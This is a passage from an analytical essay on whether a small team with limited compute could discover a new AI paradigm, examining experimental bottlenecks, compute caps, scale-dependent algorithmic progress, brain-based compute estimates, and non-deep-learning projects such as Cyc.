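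The data can't show which version is right. The staff figures include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported ratio of research to training spending, for OpenAI in 2024, and they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research as on training every year. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate based on those experiments badly wrong. The more optimistic estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when they used a different method.

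The formula also treats all researchers as interchangeable, so it can't be used to estimate how much one exceptional thinker could achieve without experiments. That is the case many people have in mind when they argue that a lone researcher could make a breakthrough.

How well small experiments predict large ones may matter more for a small project. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model. If tests at a thousandth of the frontier scale are reliable, a project can run 1,000 of them with the compute needed for one full-sized run. By Barnett's figures, a frontier training run in 2025 took roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A test at a thousandth of that scale would take 32 H100s between nine days and three months, and a full-sized run would take them 25 to 250 years.

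### Experiments as a bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu returned to the problem with seven other economists and AI researchers in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026). They describe the earlier findings as inconclusive and say it is still unclear whether researchers need more experimental compute as models grow. If they do, better researchers, whether human or AI, will eventually run short of compute to test their ideas.

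AI companies' spending suggests that experiments are valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on work other than final training runs, and similar estimates for Chinese companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. But a rich company will buy any experiment it expects to be worth more than it costs, so its budget doesn't show that a discovery would be impossible without those experiments. Outsiders also know little about what the experiments are.

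The need for experiments probably varies with the kind of idea. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help more with improvements that take little compute to check, such as making a trained model run faster, than with new architectures, which take a lot. The same should be true of a small team, which can measure a gain in speed within minutes but has to train a new architecture to find out how well it learns. An entirely new approach to intelligence would be among the hardest ideas to check, unless its advantage showed up in small tests.

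Cunningham and colleagues suggest several ways to get better evidence. A company could randomly vary how much labour and compute its research teams get, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, though using AI systems for the extra labour would make it cheaper. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If managers expect almost no gain from doubling the staff alone but a large gain from doubling both, experiments are probably the bottleneck.

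Without such measurements, people who model AI progress have to assume an answer. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat experimental compute and existing methods as the only inputs to better methods. They consider this assumption plausible but contestable. In their model, a project with fixed hardware would keep finding improvements, but its rate of progress would fall towards zero as ideas got harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, leaves out experimental compute and counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so his results can't show whether a lack of experiments would hold those researchers back.

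### What limits on compute could prevent

If finding a new method takes little compute, governments can't prevent it just by controlling large data centres. Sastry and colleagues favour controls on compute because large clusters are easy to detect and a few companies dominate key steps in making the chips. But they list algorithmic progress among the weaknesses of such controls, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing, so a small project could probably continue under their approach.

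Barnett considered much stricter rules. One would allow each developer 10²¹ FLOP a month, but all the experiments behind the transformer would have used only 4% of one month's allowance. Another would limit the hardware that each developer could own to, say, five H100s. The government could enforce these rules through central cloud services, counters built into chips, or a registry of chip locations. He concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thinks the same is true of American export controls, because rival countries already have enough chips for this kind of research.

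In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, limits on compute would have a larger effect. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. This is partly because companies can't train such large models and partly because they can't run as many experiments. Barnett's count doesn't rule out the second effect, because he asked whether each successful project would have fit under a cap. The pace of discovery also depends on how many unsuccessful projects researchers can run, so a cap could permit every individual test and still slow the field by reducing how many people run.

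Compute limits may also restrict the discovery of new methods more in future. If Barnett's trends continue to 2028, the median new method will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, not counting methods with negligible FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A small project with 32 H100s would need two and a half years just to perform that many operations. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could slow progress, even though it would be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute used for frontier models in 2025. The hardware projection is shaky because none of the eight methods from 2024 has a hardware figure, so the trend it extends ends in 2023. It also depends on researchers continuing to use as much compute as they can get.

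Even an effective cap on compute would become less useful over time. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued under a cap, a system that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about two years. Having less compute for experiments would probably slow this progress, but the cap would still have to keep falling to block the same system. If Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, is right that one GPU is enough for general intelligence, no practical cap on compute would prevent it.

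MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the FLOP used in training runs and track AI chips to check that countries comply. It would also outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A method for training powerful systems on a handful of ordinary chips would presumably be illegal on both grounds.

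Barnett co-wrote the proposal, and his count supports the case for restricting research as well as chips. But the count also suggests that a research ban would need to reach people who need little compute, and it would be hardest to enforce against them. Inspectors can look for a data centre with thousands of GPUs, whereas a few people testing an idea on one server look much like any other programmers. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

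## Do new methods pay off without large compute?

A small project may be able to run the experiments that lead to a new method and still gain little from using it. Some improvements save the same share of compute in tiny and huge models, but others save a far larger share in huge ones, so most of their benefit goes to whoever owns the most chips.

### Gains that grow with compute

Researchers compare a new method with an older one by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the older method's compute would have to grow to match the new one. If the new method reaches a certain error with 10¹⁸ FLOP and the old one needs 3 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 3. The gain can change with scale, though people often quote a single number for a method.

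For many methods, error falls with compute along a curve of the form

L = E + A × C^(−a)

Here L is the error, C is the compute, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. A and a are constants that depend on the method. If two methods have the same a, the gain is the same at every scale. If the newer method has a larger a, its error falls faster and the gain keeps growing. Setting the two errors equal gives

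gain = (A_old / A_new)^(1/a_old) × C^(a_new/a_old − 1)

where C is the newer method's compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted such curves to LSTMs and modern transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. With E at 1.9, they got A = 39.7 and a = 0.067 for the LSTM, and A = 86.2 and a = 0.093 for the transformer. To get within 3.4 of the minimum error, the LSTM needs about 8.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and the transformer about 1.3 × 10¹⁵, a roughly 7-fold gain in compute efficiency. To get within 2.5, the LSTM needs about 8.4 × 10¹⁷ and the transformer about 3.4 × 10¹⁶, a roughly 25-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues report gains of 7.9 and 29, presumably because they used unrounded exponents. On these curves, the gain grows about 2.4-fold each time the transformer's compute grows tenfold.

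### Explaining a 22,000-fold improvement

In 2024 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published models that language-model training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out which innovations were responsible.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it matters. They took a transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapped one component at a time for an older or simpler one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Replacing rotary embeddings with the original way of marking word positions raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. The factor was 1.17 for replacing a newer type of artificial neuron and 1.67 for replacing a modern optimizer. The largest factor, 1.87, came from moving the normalisation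 step, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a manageable range, back to its earlier position.

Multiplying the separate results for four of the changes predicted a 3.55-fold gain, but reverting all four together showed only a 1.33-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. For everything they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They then added published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word-piece. This brought the total to only about 76-fold, 290 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

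Gundlach and colleagues next trained models of different sizes. Older and newer transformers improved with size at almost the same rate, so the small changes between them were worth about as much at every size. The gap between LSTMs and transformers widened with size, and the researchers extrapolated it to about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they put it at 352-fold for transformers trained following OpenAI's original advice about how much data to use. DeepMind's correction of that advice gave a further 3.7-fold gain at this scale, though it made little difference at 10²⁰ FLOP.

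Mixture of experts and the smaller changes contributed another factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues used logarithms to calculate how much of the total came from the two changes that depend on scale:

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain, and the switch to transformers alone accounts for 72%. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate. Better data, many small untested improvements, or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

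Small models have gained much less from better methods. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a good gaming GPU can perform in a couple of minutes, the gain over the period may have been only 20-fold. Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, would have brought a 32-fold gain in ten years.

All these large numbers come from very small models. The largest transformer had 29 million weights and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. By the usual formula, training that LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so even the 29-fold gap seems to depend on extrapolating the LSTM's curve. The 2023 figures extend it by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, while few have tried to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.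 We can be fairly confident that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but the figure of 352 is not reliable.

### Which innovations depend on scale?

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted seven innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. They then trained models with about 50 million and 110 million weights for a fixed number of steps and compared each with a basic version of the same size. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

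| Method | Expected type | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sparse attention** (compares each word with only some of the earlier ones) | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| **Multi-query attention** (shares keys and values to save memory) | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| **Layer normalisation** | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| **Rotary embeddings** | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
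| **Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together** | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention and multi-query attention did better in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues expected, but they only matched the basic version. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to show whether these trends continue. The results are also inconsistent. Sparse attention reached a lower error than the basic version in the larger model, which should mean a gain of at least 1 under Sanderson and colleagues' definition.

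Both studies find that the transformer is by far the most valuable innovation and that its advantage depends on scale. Sanderson and colleagues use the original translation results to estimate its gain at 20 to 50 times. Both studies also find that rotary embeddings and better normalisation give modest gains in small models.

Gundlach and colleagues count mixture of experts as a constant 2x gain, while Sanderson and colleagues count it as a compute-dependent gain of 7x to 11x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) supports the second view, citing two later studies in which the gain kept growing with compute. One estimated it at 7x at 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20x at only 10²⁰ FLOP. If these studies are right, Gundlach and colleagues understated how much progress depends on scale.

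### How fast are methods improving?

Ho's estimate implies that the compute needed for a given result fell roughly threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. However, this rate depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers that grow every year without any change in design. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

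Forethought used figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper to compare efficiency gains with growing and fixed compute. When compute grew as it did historically, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain came from the switch to transformers. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore stay effective for longer than Barnett's calculation suggests, because he assumed the compute needed for a given capability would keep falling by two-thirds a year.

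Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at how quickly developers learned to match earlier models with less compute. It tracked the least training compute that any model had used to reach each of several scores on a benchmark index. Between 2023 and 2025, this fell about 16-fold a year at the median score and about 60-fold a year in an average across scores with subjectively chosen weights.

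Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the method was unreliable because its results varied so much. One score gave a rate of about 2 and another nearly 30,000. He also argued that the comparison favours newer models, since developers may tune them to the benchmarks and many use extra compute to reason before answering. He first suspected that a few inefficient older models had caused the high rates, but withdrew this when the median stayed high without them. He still agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate for catching up.

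Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, estimated that overall efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho found a gain that large hard to explain by design changes alone and thought that better data and methods whose benefits depend on scale were both important.

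One way to improve the data is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% as much training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. A small project can catch up quickly only if someone else has already built a more capable model.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of better data and better model design between 2019 and 2025. On what they call a naive interpretation, data accounted for most of the progress. Early datasets contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while later ones drew on the whole web and were filtered with trained classifiers to keep the most useful pages.

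Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides progress in language models into five parts: better learning algorithms, ways to handle longer texts, more efficient use of hardware, better data, and changes such as reasoning training that are hard to express as efficiency. He guesses that, apart from the transformer and DeepMind's correction, learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or at most about 30% a year. Gains from tuning software to hardware can't continue forever, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity.

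Byrnes tested his account on nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat seven years later cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, software tuning 2.5 and better data 8. He chose these numbers to show that his account was plausible, and he says he has no experience of training language models. One person can now afford to train a model that matches GPT-2, but if Byrnes is roughly right, better learning algorithms account for only about a quarter of the saving on a log scale (log 5 / log 600 ≈ 0.25).

 

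### What a small project can see on one GPU

A small project can misjudge a method whose benefit depends on scale. The method may look useless in a small test but be excellent at large scale, or look excellent in a small test but stop helping as the model grows.

Suppose a new method is half as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁷ FLOP, but its relative efficiency grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer's did. It would be slightly ahead at 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 7 times as efficient at 10²⁰ and about 40 times at 10²². At 40% of peak speed, one H100 performs 10¹⁷ FLOP in about four minutes, 10¹⁸ in about 40 minutes and 10²⁰ in three days. A researcher with one H100 would therefore miss the method's advantage in a four-minute test but could find it in a longer one.

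If the method started out 100 times less efficient, it would catch up only at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That would take more than two weeks on 32 H100s, and few people would spend so long on a method that had done worse in every earlier test.

The transformer had an advantage even at small scale. On Gundlach's curves, it was about seven times as efficient as the LSTM in runs that take a gaming GPU a minute or two. Its inventors could see this advantage, but they couldn't have known how large it would become. A method that was worse at small scale would be much harder to find, and histories of successful methods may leave out such cases because nobody pursued them.

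Researchers also often overrate methods that work well only at small scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor training data helped small models but eventually did more harm than good as compute grew. The Stanford results on Muon, whose advantage shrank in larger models, may be another example.

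A small project can get some evidence of whether a method will work at larger scale by testing it at several model sizes and comparing the slopes. Each of Gundlach's full sets of runs took only about 12 hours on eight V100s, an older type of data-centre GPU, so the same server could test 100 methods in 50 days. But every method needs careful tuning at each size, and extrapolating far turns a small error in the slope into a huge one. Some methods also give no useful signal in small models. For example, training a model by rewarding correct solutions works only if the model sometimes finds one.

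In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) discusses a similar objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argued that small experiments can be extrapolated and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can run the largest ones. Josephson, who worked on the study with Sanderson, replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A project with 32 H100s could run the smallest of these experiments, though only one at a time.

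Large companies may also find scale-dependent methods more easily. Forethought points out that if nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built first version would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin at frontier scale. An outsider might have the idea years earlier, when its advantage is still small, but a company with enough compute would need less skill or luck to notice the advantage. A large advantage at frontier scale is therefore less likely to stay hidden for long, provided that someone at such a company tries the method.

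### Would another paradigm behave the same way?

All this evidence comes from language models, and Byrnes doubts it applies to the different kind of AI he expects to replace them. He thinks this AI's abilities won't depend on training data and that it will need very little compute to reach general intelligence. If he is right, better data would matter much less, and researchers could test changes far more quickly. The history of LSTMs and transformers can't show whether such a method exists.

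Byrnes favours the view that researchers quickly get close to the limit of a new method's efficiency once they have the right approach. Others think a method needs thousands of person-years of improvements before it becomes efficient. Byrnes bases his view on the basic transformer, which he believes needed less than a tenfold improvement in its learning algorithm after 2018. If the same is true of other methods, a small team with the right idea could do without much of the later work by other researchers.

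Byrnes himself calls this weak evidence. Critics of an earlier draft listed many newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including several in DeepSeek's models. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these fell outside the period the team had studied. A team starting outside deep learning, without the research, chips and software that helped the transformer, might also need a long time to reach the equivalent of the 2017 design, even if later improvements came quickly.

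## How little compute could general intelligence need?

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, and it runs on about 20 watts. People who expect a new paradigm to need far less compute than deep learning therefore often start by estimating how much computation the brain does. A computer that can do as much should be powerful enough for general intelligence if someone writes the right program.

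### Counting the brain's operations

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the best-known recent estimate. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and considered four estimation methods.

The method he trusts most starts from the brain's signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a signal crosses each one roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each crossing:

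Low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP per second

High: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Another method scales up the compute used by an artificial system that does the job of one part of the brain. If a program matched 1% of the brain using 10¹³ FLOP per second, matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith applied this method to the visual cortex and the retina, but gave it less weight because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does, and the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

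Physics also limits how much the brain can compute. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. On 20 watts, the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If the equivalent of one FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. The remaining method, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, uses how much information travels around the brain.

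Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and he put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. He estimated how much would be enough, not the minimum, so a program that works differently from the brain might need much less. He also warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on these questions.

A small project's 32 H100s could run about a dozen human-level systems at human speed, if Carlsmith's central figure is right and memory doesn't limit them. This assumes each GPU runs at 40% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Renting the two or three GPUs needed for one system would cost less per hour than many people earn.

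### A lifetime or a billion years?

Training usually takes far more compute than running the finished system. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. To estimate training compute based on the brain, one has to decide what counts as the brain's training.

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used two very different answers in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world. Her lifetime anchor counts everything one brain does between birth and adulthood. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so

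10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Her evolution anchor is the total computation done by the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors over roughly a billion years, because that process produced the brain's design. She put it at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is 10¹⁷ times as much and more than any project could buy.

Cotra multiplied the 10²⁴ FLOP figure by 1,000 because she expected artificial learning systems to be less efficient than the brain, as Steven Byrnes explains in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). The result, 10²⁷ FLOP, is more than the largest training runs of 2025 are thought to have used. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% weight in her forecast, partly because several companies could already have afforded such a run and none had produced a transformative system.

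Byrnes replied that companies can't run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He also thought the factor of 1,000 counted the same inefficiency twice, since an estimate in FLOP already describes the work a chip would have to do. He didn't answer Cotra's further point that many models learn from far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and instead assumed that the new algorithm would learn as efficiently as the brain.

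### A lifetime for $200,000

A reader's comment on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) suggested that a human lifetime of computation might amount to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have cost about $200,000 at the time and would cost about $30,000 five years later. This figure is a third of Cotra's starting point, a small difference given the uncertainty. OpenAI used about the same amount of compute to train GPT-3, so this much has been affordable for years.

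The price looks somewhat low. At 40% of peak speed, the calculation takes

3 × 10²³ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 7.5 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 208,000 hours on one H100

The bill would be $200,000 only if the GPU cost 96 cents an hour. H100s commonly rented for $2 to $3 an hour in 2025, which would bring it to about $420,000 to $630,000. At $2 an hour, the $200,000 estimate would still fit if the algorithm could use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. The fall to $30,000 also looks optimistic. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year, the rate Barnett used, $200,000 would fall to about $54,000 in five years.

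These corrections don't change much for a small project. With 32 H100s, it could complete one lifetime of training in about nine months.

### One gaming GPU

Byrnes thinks even this is far too much. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed, once people had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. In 2025 he guessed that one gaming GPU would also be enough to train such a system from scratch.

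Starting from Carlsmith's signal count, Byrnes thinks that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's synapses each second. He thinks one FLOP per signal is enough because, on one account he finds plausible, a synapse contributes to little more than simple logical operations. He then lowers the estimate by another factor of perhaps 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a chip instead of simulating nerve cells.

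Copying every detail of the Super Nintendo games console took over 100 times as much processing speed as getting its games to work. The console's processor generally ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, good-enough emulators ran on 25-megahertz computers, but a later programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful one struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz machine.

Byrnes admits that he offers no justification for the factor of 100 in the brain's case, and the claim about training depends heavily on it. With that factor, the brain's algorithm needs at most 10¹² FLOP per second, and a lifetime takes 10²¹ FLOP. A gaming GPU running at 40% of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would complete that training in about ten months, which fits Byrnes's guess of "many months". Without the factor, training would take about 80 years.

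He also says that the new paradigm will need 1,000 times less training compute than language models used in 2022. He is comparing it with GPT-4, which used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new paradigm would need 2 × 10²² FLOP, 20 times the estimate based on synapses. One gaming GPU would take 16 years to do that much computation, and a GPU five times as fast would take about three. *The longest training run* calculates that runs of more than 14 or 15 months make little sense, because someone who starts later with better chips and methods will finish first.

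Byrnes imagines that in practice researchers would use something like ten H100s, rather than a single gaming GPU, and finish in a couple of weeks. At 40% of peak, ten H100s would need three days for 10²¹ FLOP and two months for 2 × 10²² FLOP, so his guess falls between the two. Any of these run times would be practical for a small project.

Memory might not be an obstacle either. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but Byrnes estimates that the information it has learned could be compressed to about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) or less. An RTX 4090 graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory.

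### Is FLOP the right measure?

Carlsmith's estimates assume only that a computer doing that much floating-point arithmetic could get the same results as the brain, if it had enough memory and could move data quickly enough. The brain itself need not do anything like floating-point arithmetic. In practice, moving and storing data is often the harder problem. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

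AI Impacts compared brains and computers by how many signals they can pass between points in a network each second. It put the brain at 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ signals per second, according to Byrnes's 2021 article. The best supercomputer reached about 2.4 × 10¹³ in 2014 and 10¹⁴ in 2021. On this measure, matching a brain takes one or several of the world's best supercomputers.

Byrnes answered that the test sends signals between random points, so in a large machine nearly all of them must travel between chips. Most of the brain's connections, however, are short. He calculated that if 400 chips each handled a cube of brain 13.5 millimetres across, only about a thousandth of the signals would have to leave their chip. He warned that his figures were rough and that he was no expert on splitting work between chips, but his basic point is sound.

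GPUs reach 40% of their peak speed on neural networks because the hardware and software suit large, regular multiplications. A new algorithm with sparse, irregular signals might reach only 1% at first. One lifetime of computation, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would then take 30 years on 32 H100s instead of nine months, even though the number of operations is the same.

### What evolution contributed

A newborn's brain already has a structure, instincts and a way of learning, and the lifetime anchor leaves out the compute it took to evolve them. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much of the evolutionary process a programmer would have to repeat.

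Byrnes thinks a programmer would have to repeat very little of evolution's work. The human genome is fairly small, so the instructions for building a brain can't be very long. He accepts that evolution has tuned the brain's learning system, for example in how its parts connect, but he expects a small team could find suitable settings by trial and error. The evolution anchor certainly assumes a more wasteful search than engineers would need, because evolution tries changes at random and can judge them only by which animals survive and breed, whereas an engineer can see why a design failed.

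But a short set of instructions can still be very hard to find. Researchers have to either work out how the brain learns or find another design that works. Another commenter on Byrnes's post asked why the right figure should lie near one lifetime and not closer to evolution on a logarithmic scale. The midpoint on that scale is about 3 × 10³² FLOP, hundreds of thousands of times the compute of the largest training runs of 2025. Nobody has a good reason to choose the midpoint, but it shows how much the answer depends on the share of evolution's search that researchers have to repeat.

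### The first version

Carlsmith and Byrnes estimate how much compute an efficient program would need, but the first working version of a technology is usually inefficient. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, one critic expected early versions of a brain-like system to need perhaps 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. On this view, a company with a large cluster would have a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

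Byrnes gave two reasons to doubt this. Many more people experiment on small clusters than on giant ones, so a start-up or university group could well find the method first and try to reach human-level intelligence on the machines it already has. He also expects researchers to make the easy efficiency improvements early, while the method still looks unimportant, because nobody wants to wait a year for a result that a few months of programming could speed up.

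That is plausible if the first version is 10 times too slow, but much less so if it is 1,000 times too slow. In the second case, a lifetime's training on 32 H100s would take about 740 years. A small project would therefore have to find most of the improvements using tests far too small to show general intelligence, and its researchers might not know that they had the right algorithm.

Existing AI gives some reason to expect that training would take far more compute than running. In 2023 Byrnes noted that the brain's ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower than one would expect by extrapolating from language models. He had no great explanation for the difference. The low estimates assume that a new algorithm would share the brain's advantage, but no artificial system has yet shown it across anything close to the full range of human abilities.

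### The cost of the search

Brain-based estimates may put the compute needed to run a general intelligence within reach of a small project, but they don't estimate what it would take to find the algorithm. Carlsmith says he doesn't discuss how hard it would be to create the software. The lifetime anchor adds the compute for one successful training run, but assumes an algorithm that already works.

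Suppose a project needs 1,000 full-length trials to find that algorithm, a number invented to show how the cost grows. The table assumes H100s that run at 40% of peak speed and rent for $2 an hour.

| Estimate of one run | FLOP | One run on 32 H100s | 1,000 runs on 32 H100s | Rent for 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brain's algorithm written directly for a chip** | 10²¹ | 22 hours | 2.5 years | $1.4 million |
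| **A thousandth of GPT-4's training** | 2 × 10²² | 18 days | 50 years | $28 million |
| **The "$200,000" lifetime** | 3 × 10²³ | 9 months | 740 years | $420 million |
| **Lifetime at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second** | 10²⁴ | 2.5 years | 2,500 years | $1.4 billion |
| **The same lifetime, 1,000 times less efficient** | 10²⁷ | 2,500 years | 2.5 million years | $1.4 trillion |

A small project could run the whole search only if the lowest estimate is right, and that estimate includes Byrnes's unexplained factor of 100. If either of the next two estimates is right, the project could complete a successful run but not 1,000 failed ones.

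Byrnes doubts that anyone would need so many full-length runs. In 2021 he guessed that one or two might be enough, alongside many smaller studies. He believes OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once, after choosing its settings from smaller experiments. Researchers might also be able to repair a partly trained system instead of starting again. But OpenAI was enlarging a method that already worked, and it had measured how performance changed with size. Someone with a new paradigm would have no such measurements at first.

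Shorter trials would help a great deal if early progress predicted the final result. A two-year-old child has lived for about 6 × 10⁷ seconds, 6% of the 30 years in the lifetime anchor, and already learns words and solves simple problems in ways that would be remarkable in a new kind of machine. A thousand trials of that length would use as much compute as about 60 full ones. Under the $200,000 estimate, running them on 32 H100s would still take about 47 years, so most trials would have to be much shorter or use a much smaller system.

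The search takes money and research time as well as compute. Byrnes himself says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns, without success. Most of that spending went to experiments on brains and the salaries of the people who ran them. A small project can read the results, but it can't use the number of FLOP in a brain to estimate how much more work is needed.

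If the search needs many full-length trials, low costs per run help large companies too. Once it had an idea worth testing, a company with 24,000 H100s could complete 1,000 of these $200,000 runs in about a year.

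## What have projects outside deep learning achieved?

A few projects have tried for years, some for decades, to build general intelligence without deep learning. The best known are Cyc, NARS, OpenCog (succeeded by Hyperon) and the Thousand Brains Project.

| | Approach | Began | People | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyc** | Hand-written common sense and logic | 1984 | About 50 | About $200 million |
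| **NARS** | Reasoning with too little knowledge and time | 1980s | Pei Wang and a few students and collaborators | Mostly university research |
| **OpenCog and Hyperon** | Several methods sharing one store of knowledge | 2008 | Company staff and open-source volunteers | Part of the $36 million that its main backer, SingularityNET, raised in 2017 |
| **Thousand Brains Project** | Software modelled on the brain's cortex | 2024 | A small staff and volunteers | About $2.7 million from the Gates Foundation |

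### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project because he thought a lack of knowledge was the main reason computers learned slowly. He wanted people to write down common sense, the things that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them. Once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it was supposed to learn the rest by reading.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? Cyc needs six rules to answer:

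- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- People love their children.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- People who see an event know who did what.
- People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant.
- Happy people smile.

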